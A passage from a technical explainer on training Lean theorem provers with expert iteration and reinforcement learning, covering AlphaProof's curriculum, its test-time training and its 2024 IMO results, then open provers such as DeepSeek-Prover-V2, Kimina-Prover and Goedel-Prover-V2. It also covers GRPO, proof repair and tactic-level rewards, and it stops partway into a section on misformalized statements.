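The team collected about 1 million problems written in ordinary language. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated them into about 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong. On a test of 50 IMO problems, the translator got 60% right on the first try. Hubert and colleagues argue that a wrong translation is still a formal problem that AlphaProof can train on. The team also added about 3,500 statements that people had formalized by hand.

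Because so many of the statements were unreliable, any given one might be false. For each attempt, the training system therefore chose at random, with equal odds, whether AlphaProof should prove the statement or disprove it by proving its negation. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n holds for n = 0 up to 39, but fails at n = 40 because 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41². A disproof only has to present n = 40 and check the arithmetic.

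AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so a false statement can still produce training data in the form of a disproof. In the earlier loops, false statements used up searches in every round without ever producing a proof. The drawback of AlphaProof's approach is that many attempts cannot succeed, since no search can disprove a true statement or prove a false one.

A program called the matchmaker decides which statements to attempt. It gives each one a weight based on its record:

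| Record of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| New, tried fewer than eight times, or solved in only some recent attempts | 1 |
| Still unsolved after that | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The matchmaker counteracts the extra weight that basic expert iteration gives to easy statements. Statements that AlphaProof reliably proves almost disappear from the curriculum, while those it proves half the time keep their full weight.

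The matchmaker also sets how long each search can run. A new statement gets 250 simulations, and every failure in its recent record raises the budget by 17%, up to 16,000. Eight failures bring it to about 880 simulations, and it takes 27 to reach the maximum. Most searches on new statements are therefore short, and the long ones go to statements with several failed attempts.

AlphaProof learns only from successful attempts. Each proof or disproof becomes a series of examples, each pairing a proof state with the tactic that worked there. The policy learns to reproduce the tactic, and the value function learns to predict the return. About 90% of each training batch comes from a store of up to 60 million of these examples, and the other 10% from the human proofs in mathlib. Over a million training steps of 4,096 examples each, each human example appeared about 1,400 times on average.

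Because AlphaProof learns only from successes, its value function never trains on goals that the search failed to prove, whereas OpenAI's had a bucket for them. AlphaProof's value function learns to predict how long a proof will be if one exists, not whether one exists. It might therefore predict that a false goal is three steps from completion, and only attempting the proof would reveal the error.

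The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for 20 days. That is about a minute and a half of chip time per statement. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days.

By the end of the run, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of the statements, and it kept improving on problems outside the training set. It also needed much less search. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, while earlier versions could not reach that score even with far more simulations. This agrees with what Lample and colleagues found for their fixed model.

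### How much of this is expert iteration?

AlphaProof uses the same basic loop as in 2022. In one way, it is closer to plain expert iteration than the board-game programs were. The Hex program's network learned to copy the tree search's choice in each position, while AlphaProof's policy copies the search's tactics only when they end up in an accepted proof.

AlphaProof's value learning and search extend the basic loop, although neither was entirely new. OpenAI's prover had already learned to predict proof length, and Lample and colleagues had already combined tree search with continuous model updates. AlphaProof's return also trains the network to compare different ways of splitting a goal, and its search uses these estimates to allocate simulations. The disproofs and the matchmaker change what the model practises on, whereas a standard expert-iteration loop keeps this fixed.

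Researchers disagreed about whether the tree search was worth the trouble. Lean users debated this in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a forum thread that Eric Wieser of DeepMind started on the day of the announcement. One of them quoted Polu, the lead author of OpenAI's provers, who said he had tried hard to benefit from this kind of search but had never convinced himself that it beat sampling proofs and retraining. He bet that simple expert iteration would have worked well here too. The one possible advantage he saw was that a value function might teach the model to prefer short proofs, while expert iteration can only replace a proof in the training set with a better one.

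Jason Rute, another participant, answered that the method is both a way to search and a way to learn. He wasn't sure it was the best way to search, but he pointed out that it had learned much faster than expert iteration in Lample and colleagues' experiments.

Hubert and colleagues measured the performance of the whole system. They did not publish a run that replaced the tree search with plain sampling and kept everything else the same, so it is unclear from their results how much of that performance came from the search and how much from the 80 million statements or the computing power.

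### Training on a single problem

Some problems are so hard that even a long search finds no proof. Ordinary training can't help either, because there are no successful attempts to learn from. For these problems, AlphaProof runs its training loop again on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

The first problem of the 2024 IMO is a good example of why variants help. The task is to find all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer. An easier variant would assume that α is an integer. The rounding then makes no difference, and the sum is αn(n + 1)/2. This is a multiple of n for every n exactly when α is even, which is also the answer to the full problem. A prover that can't solve the original might prove the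 easier version, learn from it, and move on to a slightly harder one.

AlphaProof gets its variants in several stages:

1. Gemini writes them in Lean, guided by examples from a collection of 791 problems paired with variants. It may simplify or generalize the problem, suggest a lemma, look for an analogy or write out steps of a possible proof.
2. Another program makes systematic small changes to the problem's hypotheses and goals.
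3. Lean removes anything that isn't a well-formed statement.
4. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the original, go back to Gemini as starting points for more. This can repeat up to 15 times.

This produces hundreds of thousands of different variants of each target problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the target itself, proving some and disproving others as in the main run. Search budgets grow faster than in the main run, starting at 125 simulations and doubling with each failure, so a statement reaches 16,000 after seven failures. A quarter of the training data comes from mathlib and the main run. Once the copy proves the target, it stops working on that problem and its variants.

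Test-time training produces a model specialized for the problems in that run, so the next hard problem requires another run. In that respect it is more like a very long search than like OpenAI's training in 2022, which helped with any number of later problems.

### Results at different budgets

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three problem sets. The first was the test half of miniF2F, after they had corrected faulty statements. The second, formal-imo, contains 258 past IMO problems that experts formalized. It excludes geometry because mathlib lacked many of the necessary concepts. The third consisted of 189 PutnamBench problems from even-numbered years since 1990.

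| Method | Compute per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier result on the same PutnamBench problems was 5.3%, from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model released in 2025. AlphaProof scored five times as high with two minutes of computation per problem. Its best scores were records in November 2025, but Logical Intelligence's prover has since solved all of PutnamBench.

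To keep test problems out of training, the team removed Lean code from the initial text collection and, before translation, removed any problem that closely resembled a test problem. The initial text may still have contained solutions in ordinary language. When a PutnamBench problem asks for an answer, the proofs in the supplement start from a statement that includes it, so AlphaProof didn't have to find it.

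The table doesn't show whether test-time training is better than a search using the same amount of compute, because the longest search took 12 TPU-hours per problem and the shortest test-time training took 100 times as much. The search results can be used to estimate this roughly. Increasing search compute 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem, added 10.5 points on formal-imo, or about 4 points for every tenfold increase. If that rate had continued, a search of 500 TPU-days per problem would have reached about 56% on formal-imo and 53% on the PutnamBench problems, compared with 58.3% and 56.1% for test-time training.

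By that estimate, the advantage of test-time training is only 2 or 3 points. The true advantage is probably larger, because the gains from extra search tend to shrink, as they did for GPT-f. Nobody has published the 500-day search needed to check this.

AlphaProof's results on the IMO problems also varied by subject. With the largest budget, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Combinatorics problems often describe a game or an arrangement of objects, which is awkward to express in Lean. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where it got a third of its test problems right on the first try, so AlphaProof may have had worse practice material in that subject.

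### The 2024 Olympiad

The team stopped the main training before the organizers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had told DeepMind that they cared more about whether the system could solve the problems than whether it could translate them. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated three of the five, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

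Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and the experts left the answers blank. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in Wieser's forum thread, said he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if people had supplied the answers. Instead, Gemini 1.5 Pro used Python to help generate 500 candidate answers for each problem, and the correct answer was always among them.

AlphaProof then tried to disprove the candidates, with up to ten minutes of search for each. For the three problems that it eventually solved, it eliminated these shares of the wrong answers:

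- 99% for Problem 1
- 98% for Problem 2
- 7% for Problem 6

The low figure for Problem 6 makes sense because answers that are too large are hard to rule out. For many problems, one counterexample is enough to rule out a wrong answer. But Problem 6 asks for the smallest c for which a certain bound always holds, so showing that a candidate is too large requires proving a smaller bound, which is the hard part of the problem.

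Test-time training then produced proofs for all three problems, taking two to three days on each. They included Problem 6, the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. The other two problems, both in combinatorics, remained unsolved. One was so hard to express in Lean that the experts had not managed it by the end of the first day.

AlphaProof's three solutions earned 21 points. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds and brought the total to 28 out of 42. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), that was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave each solution full marks.

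The comparison with a silver medalist applies to the score but not the working conditions. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve all six problems. Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more with three days per problem. MiniMax's *MaxProof* recounts that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level a year later, at the 2025 IMO.

AlphaProof's proofs were strange. Floris van Doorn, another participant in the forum thread, noticed that the proof of Problem 2 begins with induction on the number 12. The substance of the argument is all in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. Someone asked whether the system should get a higher reward for shorter proofs. The method published a year later does reward them, but the search stops at the first proof it finds, so a useless step can remain. Kim Morrison, also in the thread, thought the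 odd style showed that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs.

A single success may also be hard to repeat. A chart in the Nature paper marks Problem 2 as unsolved, although the paper includes AlphaProof's proof of it. A reader asked about this in a later forum thread, Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), but had received no answer by the end of February 2026. The chart may come from a separate run that happened not to find a proof.

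### Cost and scope

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups, and that days of computation on one problem is too much. Translation and main training together took about 180,000 TPU-days, which would cost about $8.6 million at an assumed $2 per TPU-hour. At that price, a two-minute search would cost about 7 cents, a 12-hour search $24, and 500 days of test-time training $24,000. Logical Intelligence's PutnamBench solutions cost about $74 each, far less than the 500-day runs.

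Testing can take more compute than training. At 500 TPU-days per problem, the 258 IMO problems and 189 Putnam problems take about 223,000 TPU-days, more than was needed to translate the 80 million statements and train on them.

The researchers point out that AlphaProof's successes were mostly in competition mathematics at the advanced high-school and undergraduate levels. These problems draw on a fixed library of concepts and resemble one another to some degree. Research often requires new definitions and theories, but AlphaProof's loop has no step that creates them. The loop only rewards proving or disproving statements it is given. The researchers write that judging which ideas are interesting remains an open problem.

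Buzzard had made a similar point in 2024, arguing that IMO problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques. Morrison was more optimistic. In her experience, research often depends on small lemmas that are plausible but uncertain, and quick confirmation from a prover would be useful even if nobody could understand the proof. Later work partly supports her view. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, reports that DeepMind now also uses AlphaProof as a tool for a general language model, in a system that has resolved nine open Erdős problems.

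Changes to mathlib can break proofs that Lean previously accepted. In November 2025, Timothy Chow copied one of AlphaProof's published proofs into a newer version of Lean and got an error. The proof was valid with the versions of Lean and mathlib that AlphaProof had used, but mathlib's contributors had since changed how one of its tactics worked.

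## How do open prover models run the loop?

Few groups could afford to train a system like AlphaProof, but since 2024 researchers have released smaller provers and their training recipes. Most of these provers write a whole proof before Lean checks any of it, whereas AlphaProof and the provers of 2020 to 2022 chose one tactic at a time.

### From single tactics to whole proofs

A tactic-by-tactic prover receives the remaining goals after every tactic, while a whole-proof model generates the entire proof from the theorem statement alone and sends it to Lean once.

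Generating whole proofs makes sampling simpler. The attempts are independent, so a cluster of GPUs can generate thousands of them at once, with no search tree to maintain and no waiting for Lean between tactics. But the model has to predict what the goals will look like after each tactic. If it gets this wrong in the third line, Lean rejects the whole proof, while a tactic-by-tactic prover would discard the failed tactic and try another.

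Budgets for whole-proof provers count complete attempts, each checked with one Lean run, so they aren't directly comparable to search budgets. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists a budget of 256 × 32 × 600, or about 4.9 million, for InternLM2.5-StepProver, a tactic-by-tactic prover from 2024, but that number counts pieces of a search rather than complete proofs.

Crediting individual steps also becomes harder. OpenAI's provers learned from labels on individual goals, but a whole-proof model gets a single pass-or-fail result for an output that may run to thousands of tokens, and a proof can fail because of one misspelled lemma name.

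In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) expected whole-proof generation to be harder in Lean than in Isabelle, which has powerful automation for filling in small steps. So they kept generating proofs one tactic at a time, but trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a short informal thought before each tactic. Human proofs don't contain such thoughts, so GPT-4 looked at human tactics and wrote 52,438 thoughts that could have led to them.

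They then ran two rounds of expert iteration, with 32 attempts per mathlib theorem and at most three proofs kept for each. The first round took about four days on eight A100 GPUs and produced 32,231 new training steps, and the second produced 19,324. On miniF2F-test, pass@32 went up as follows:

| Stage | pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Trained on human tactics | 29.5% |
| Trained on GPT-4's thoughts as well | 32.8% |
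| After round 1 | 34.0% |
| After round 2 | 34.8% |

The thoughts added 3.3 points and the two rounds added 2.0. Expert iteration without any thoughts reached only 30.7%.

The thoughts also caused trouble for best-first search, which ranks states by the probability of the text that led to them. Lin, Sun and colleagues suspected that this probability is a poor guide to quality once the text includes prose. They replaced the search with independent attempts run in parallel, much as whole-proof models do.

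### DeepSeek-Prover and its successor

The first DeepSeek-Prover, from 2024, wrote whole Lean proofs. Its developers used a language model to translate mathematics problems into Lean, filtered out bad statements and trained on the proofs Lean accepted. Ren and colleagues kept the procedure largely unchanged for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In each round, the current best model attempts the problems that earlier rounds left unsolved, and the accepted proofs join the training set for the next model. Because the model doesn't retry solved problems, easy statements don't fill up the training data.

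DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has a 7-billion-parameter and a 671-billion-parameter version, each with two modes. In the quick mode, it writes Lean code straight away. In the reasoning mode, it first works through the problem in ordinary language, which makes the larger model's output about nine times as long. DeepSeek trained the quick mode with expert iteration because short outputs make each round faster.

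Reasoning mode produces longer outputs, but it solved more problems with fewer total tokens. On miniF2F-test, the larger model scored 82.4% with 32 attempts per problem in reasoning mode and 78.3% with 8,192 attempts in quick mode. At the average output lengths, reasoning mode used about 216,000 tokens per problem and quick mode about 6.2 million. Some of the advantage may come from extra training, since only reasoning mode went through a further stage of reinforcement learning.

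### Splitting a proof into subgoals

Ren and colleagues had no examples of reasoning about hard proofs to train a model on, so they created some by dividing the work between two models. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, could plan a proof but struggled to write complete Lean code. They paired it with a specialized 7-billion-parameter prover that could write Lean but couldn't solve the harder problems in one attempt.

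Consider the theorem that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number n. A plan for it might look like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem twelve_dvd (n : ℕ) : 12 ∣ 4 ^ (n + 1) + 20 := by
  have h1 : 4 ^ (n + 1) % 12 = 4 := by sorry
  have h2 : (4 ^ (n + 1) + 20) % 12 = 0 := by sorry
  exact Nat.dvd_of_mod_eq_zero h2
```

Each `have` line states an intermediate fact, and `%` gives the remainder after division. Because Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a proof, it can check that the final step follows from `h2` before anyone has proved `h2`. The method then has four steps:

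1. DeepSeek-V3 reasons about the problem in ordinary language and writes a sketch of this kind.
2. A program turns each `have` line into a theorem of its own, with the earlier facts as hypotheses. Here the second theorem may assume `h1`, which leaves only some arithmetic with remainders.
3. The 7-billion-parameter prover tries to prove each of these smaller theorems.
4. If it proves them all, the program puts the proofs in place of the `sorry`s, and the result is a complete proof of the original theorem.

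The researchers kept the cases where the small prover had failed on the whole problem but succeeded on every piece. They attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to each finished proof. The resulting few hundred examples were enough to start training the reasoning mode.

The subgoals also became practice problems, and the curriculum included each one in two versions, with and without the earlier facts as hypotheses. Without `h1`, the second fact above is harder to prove because the prover has to work out the remainder of 4ⁿ⁺¹ itself. A theorem that is too hard to prove can therefore still provide several statements of intermediate difficulty, which OpenAI's team lacked in 2022.

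During the later reinforcement learning, the model's finished proofs often did not follow the plan in its reasoning. Early in training, Ren and colleagues penalized proofs that left out planned lemmas, and they report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

During training, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of the validation half of miniF2F. The finished 671-billion-parameter model raised the total to 91.0%, with up to 8,192 attempts at each remaining problem. The validation problems were part of the curriculum, so these figures measure how well the method collects proofs of known problems, and only the test half measures how well the model handles new ones.

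### What a failed proof contributes

The reinforcement learning stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in 2024. Like expert iteration, GRPO samples several proofs of a statement and has Lean mark each one 1 or 0, but it uses the marks differently.

For a statement x with G sampled proofs y₁ to y_G and rewards r₁ to r_G, expert iteration maximizes

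$$L_{\text{EI}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y. GRPO first compares each reward with the rest of its group. The result is called the advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. GRPO then maximizes

$$L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

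Here |y_i| is the length of the proof in tokens, and ρ_{i,t} is the new probability of token t divided by its probability when the proof was sampled. With ε = 0.2, clipping stops the objective from rewarding increases of more than 20% in a token's probability in an accepted proof, or decreases of more than 20% in a failed one. The last term penalizes the model for moving far from a reference model.

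Suppose a model writes eight proofs and Lean accepts two. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. An accepted proof has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and a failed one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

| | Weight in expert iteration | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two accepted proofs | 1 | +1.73 |
| Each of the six failed proofs | 0 | −0.58 |

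Expert iteration doesn't train on the six failed proofs. GRPO trains the model to make them less likely, and together they carry as much weight as the two successes (6 × 0.58 ≈ 2 × 1.73).

This difference is smaller than it looks, because expert iteration also makes failed proofs less likely whenever it makes accepted ones more likely, since the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1. If the samples come from the current model, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. For a single statement, the negative weights help mainly by making the update less noisy, which matters when there are only eight samples.

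Dividing by the standard deviation has a clearer effect because it changes the relative weight of statements. Expert iteration without deduplication weights statements by success rate, so a statement proved in 90% of attempts gets 90 times as much weight as one proved in 1%. In GRPO with groups of eight, the total weight on accepted proofs is only about eight times as large for the easier statement.

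GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every proof passes or every proof fails, because all the advantages are then zero. If a model proves a statement in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of containing no correct proof. Teams therefore choose the problems for this stage carefully. Ren and colleagues picked challenging problems that their model could already solve sometimes, and sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 problems per step.

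Expert iteration can train on accepted proofs from an earlier model or another group's model, whereas GRPO needs fairly recent samples from the model it is updating. The open provers mostly use expert iteration or similar training first and reinforcement learning afterwards, so their final scores don't show which method is better.

### Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover

Kimina-Prover relies more on reinforcement learning. In *Kimina-Prover Preview*, Wang, Unsal and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B, a general open model with 72 billion parameters, and released smaller versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion. They wanted to get the benefits of a search without running one. The model tries an approach in written reasoning that mixes prose with pieces of Lean code, switching approaches when it finds problems, and then writes the complete proof.

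Li (2025), in *Kimina-Prover Preview*, a set of slides from the same team, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, wrote about 20,000 examples to teach the format. These examples started with finished proofs, and Claude filled in the reasoning afterwards, whereas DeepSeek's few hundred examples started with a plan that a prover then completed.

During reinforcement learning, the model tended to lose this format. The team filtered out samples in which the reasoning contained no tactics or didn't match the final code, and randomly discarded some failed samples. As training went on, the model's outputs grew longer and its accuracy rose.

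The first Goedel-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2025, trained on a large collection of machine-generated Lean proofs. It scored 57.6% on miniF2F-test with 32 attempts and 62.7% with 3,200. These scores predate the Kimina team's corrections to some of the benchmark's statements.

For the second version, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters in these stages:

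1. The two DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models wrote proofs for a large set of statements, and the team trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on the accepted ones.
2. The new models and the larger DeepSeek model produced examples of correcting a failed proof, and training continued with these added.
3. The team generated new statements near the edge of the models' ability. Some were subgoals left over from failed proofs. Others came from a general model, which wrote easier variants of unsolved problems and harder variants of solved ones. The models then trained on proofs of these.
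4. A modified version of GRPO trained each model for one pass over 46,000 inputs (8B) or 67,000 (32B). Half of these asked for a new proof and half for a correction.

In the first stage, the model learns from another model's proofs, so this stage isn't strictly expert iteration. It gives the model a big head start, which was possible because DeepSeek had released its weights.

In the last stage, the team used only problems that the model solved at least once but at most 75% of the time. They also removed GRPO's group normalization to avoid length bias. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages in the eight-sample example would be 0.75 and −0.25.

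Late in training, pass@1 kept rising but pass@32 fell, because the model's attempts had become too similar to one another. The team's solution was to average the parameters of the trained model, θ, with those of the model it started from, θ₀:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

The team averaged the trained model with the starting model after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning. Using a larger share of the starting model lowered pass@1, but some intermediate mixtures raised pass@32.

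### Scores that can be compared

The provers below were all tested on the Kimina team's corrected version of miniF2F-test. Ren and colleagues changed one more of its 244 statements, which could shift their scores by at most 0.4 points.

| Prover | Parameters | pass@32 | pass@1024 | pass@8192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview (small version) | 7B | 63.1% | 70.8% | – |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 72B | 68.9% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
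| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7B | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671B | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

The two DeepSeek rows show results for the reasoning mode. Goedel-Prover-V2's 8-billion-parameter model beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at every number of attempts, although it was trained partly on that model's proofs. At 32 attempts, it led by 2.2 percentage points, or about five problems.

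The larger model did better in each family, but extra attempts widened the gap between the Kimina models and narrowed it between the Goedel-Prover-V2 models. The two Kimina models solved 52.5% and 52.9% of the problems with a single attempt, and the larger one led by 7 points at 1,024 attempts. The larger Goedel-Prover-V2 model led by 3.5 points at 32 attempts but by only 2.0 at 8,192, where both models had solved over 90% of the problems.

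Scores from different papers can differ even for the same model with the same number of attempts. Lin, Tang and colleagues report 89.8% for their 32-billion-parameter model with 64 attempts, but Li, Tian and Wang (2026) got 84.4% in *Compile to Compress*. They used a newer version of Lean, and differences in the benchmark version or output length limits might also have contributed. The 5.4-point gap is larger than most improvements these papers report, so a new method needs to be tested against a baseline in the same setup.

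PutnamBench scores are harder to compare because the benchmark kept growing. With 32 attempts, the larger DeepSeek model solved 22 of 658 problems, and the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 of 644. The DeepSeek paper's results also included some proofs by its smaller model that turned out to be invalid.

### Learning to repair a proof

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the error is and usually what went wrong. Ordinary expert iteration discards this information. Goedel-Prover-V2 can take the failed proof and the error messages as input and revise the proof, up to twice per attempt.

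Allowing corrections raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on miniF2F-test from 88.1% to 90.4% with 32 attempts. But each attempt can then include up to three proofs, for a total of up to 96. Without corrections, the model scored 89.8% with 64 proofs and 90.5% with 128, so it would probably have done about as well with 96 separate proofs.

The model did better with longer chains of corrections. When Lin, Tang and colleagues allowed five corrections and a longer context, it reached 92.7% with at most 192 proofs per problem. With separate attempts, it reached 91.0% with 256 proofs and 92.2% with 8,192. Removing the error messages lowered the score significantly, so the improvement didn't come only from extra attempts.

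Each correction lengthens the model's input, which includes its earlier attempts and reasoning. Li and colleagues avoided this by giving the model only the latest failed proof, with error messages inserted at the lines where the errors occurred. In a small test, this worked better than listing the messages at the end.

One example is the theorem that 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 is divisible by 12. A failed proof used induction on n + 1 to try to show that 4ⁿ⁺¹ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. The base case is 4⁰ = 1, which leaves a remainder of 1, so Lean reported that the goal "False" was still unsolved. The model identified the base case as the problem and switched to induction on n, applied to the whole expression. The base case became 4 + 20 = 24, and Lean accepted the new proof.

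To teach the model to repair failed proofs, the researchers took problems for which a prover had written both a failed proof and a correct one. They gave both to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote an explanation of how to get from the first to the second. After training on these examples, the model went through expert iteration, in which it repeatedly tried to repair its own latest failure and the successful repairs became new training data. For Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, the two stages supplied only 4,500 and 6,700 repairs, plus an equal number of proofs that had worked the first time.

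At test time, the method builds a tree of attempts. At each step it picks either the original problem, for which it writes a fresh proof, or an earlier failure, which it tries to repair. Every repair counts toward the budget. These results are for 64 proofs per problem when the method picks at random:

| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | miniF2F-test | ProofNet | PutnamBench (of 660) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proofs only | 84.4% | 15.6% | 32 |
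| Repairs by the original model | 84.0% | 26.4% | 46 |
| After training on explained repairs | 84.8% | 26.4% | 47 |
| After expert iteration | 84.4% | 23.7% | 63 |

Expert iteration solved 16 more problems on PutnamBench, about the same gain as letting the original model repair its failures, while the explained repairs added one. Expert iteration made the result worse on ProofNet, a set of 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks, and none of these methods made much difference on miniF2F.

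Li and colleagues suggest that results on miniF2F did not improve because the model can already solve most of the problems from scratch, so repairs have little to add. Repairing a proof is a better use of the next attempt only if it is more likely to succeed than writing a new one.

Training on more ordinary proofs helped much less than training on repairs. The researchers trained another copy of the model on 43,000 proofs that had worked the first time. With 256 proofs per problem, it solved 44 Putnam problems, compared with 41 for the original model and 104 for the model trained to repair. Adding a trained value function, which estimates which failures are worth repairing, raised the repair model's total from 104 to 110.

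The repairs were also shorter than fresh proofs. On PutnamBench, the average output fell from about 10,100 tokens to 3,600, and total output roughly halved. The model had to process over nine times as much input, but processing input takes much less computing time than generating output.

Most individual repairs still fail. On the miniF2F problems that the original model couldn't solve in 64 tries, the trained model fixed about 4% of "failed to synthesize" errors, in which Lean can't find something it needs, often a technical fact about a type. It fixed only 0.07% of the errors from `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, even though these made up a quarter of the errors in its training data. A `linarith` error often means that the claim doesn't follow from the available facts, so rewriting that one line won't help.

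### Rewards for single tactics

In repair training, the model reads error messages. These messages can also help assign credit. GRPO gives every token of a failed proof the same negative advantage, including tokens in correct steps before the mistake.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, gave each tactic a score of its own:

- 1 if Lean accepted the whole proof
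- −0.05 if the proof failed but the tactic came before the first error
- −0.1 if the tactic contained the first error or came after it

Tactics after the first error get the lower score even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on a broken proof. To turn a score into an advantage, the method subtracts the share of proofs in the group that passed. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage only on the tactic's first token, which is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, and so helps determine the kind of step.

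In the eight-sample example, two proofs passed. The extra advantage is 0.75 for tactics in accepted proofs, −0.30 for tactics before the first error in a failed proof, and −0.35 for those from the error onward. Adding the ordinary advantage of −0.58 brings the totals in a failed proof to −0.88 and −0.93, so the method discourages good steps in failed proofs almost as strongly as bad ones. The distinction matters more when all eight proofs fail. Ordinary GRPO then provides no training signal, but this method still assigns −0.05 to tactics before the first error and −0.1 to the rest, so training discourages the faulty tactics twice as much.

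Kim and Yun tested this on two 7-billion-parameter provers that write Lean without any reasoning in prose. One was STP-Lean, from a project in which the prover also makes up its own problems. They trained it on 10,000 statements with four proofs per statement, which took less than a day on four A6000 GPUs. All the scores below come from the same test setup:

| STP-Lean | miniF2F-test, pass@32 | miniF2F-test, pass@64 | ProofNet-test, pass@32 | ProofNet-test, pass@64 |
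|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| GRPO with tactic rewards | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

The tactic rewards added 1.3 points over ordinary GRPO on miniF2F at 64 attempts, or about three problems. Scores vary by around half a point between repeated tests, so the effect looks real but small. For the other prover, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the gain at 64 attempts was only 0.4 points.

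The scoring details made some difference. Spreading the reward over all the tokens of a tactic lowered the result from 59.2% to 57.8%, and dropping the rule about tactics after the first error lowered it to 58.2%. Giving all tactics in failed proofs a score of −0.1 had mixed results on miniF2F (57.7% at 32 attempts and 58.7% at 64) and did worse on ProofNet.

Lean can only report where a proof breaks, which may come after the actual mistake. In the failed proof about 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20, the mistake was using induction on n + 1, but Lean accepted that step and reported an error in the base case. A tactic can also be valid but useless, for example if it proves a fact the rest of the proof never needs. It's unclear how to extend these rewards to provers that reason at length in prose, as the strongest open models do, because Lean can't check the prose.

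## What happens when the formal statement is not the intended one?

Training rewards a model for proving the formal statement it receives, regardless of how the method assigns credit. Many of these statements come from autoformalization, and the translations contain mistakes. A misformalized statement means something different from the original text, and Lean cannot detect the difference.

### How a translation goes wrong

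Buzzard gives a simple example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This definition, adapted from his, looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3:

```lean
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ¬ ∃ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n ∧ x ^ n + y ^ n = z ^ n
```

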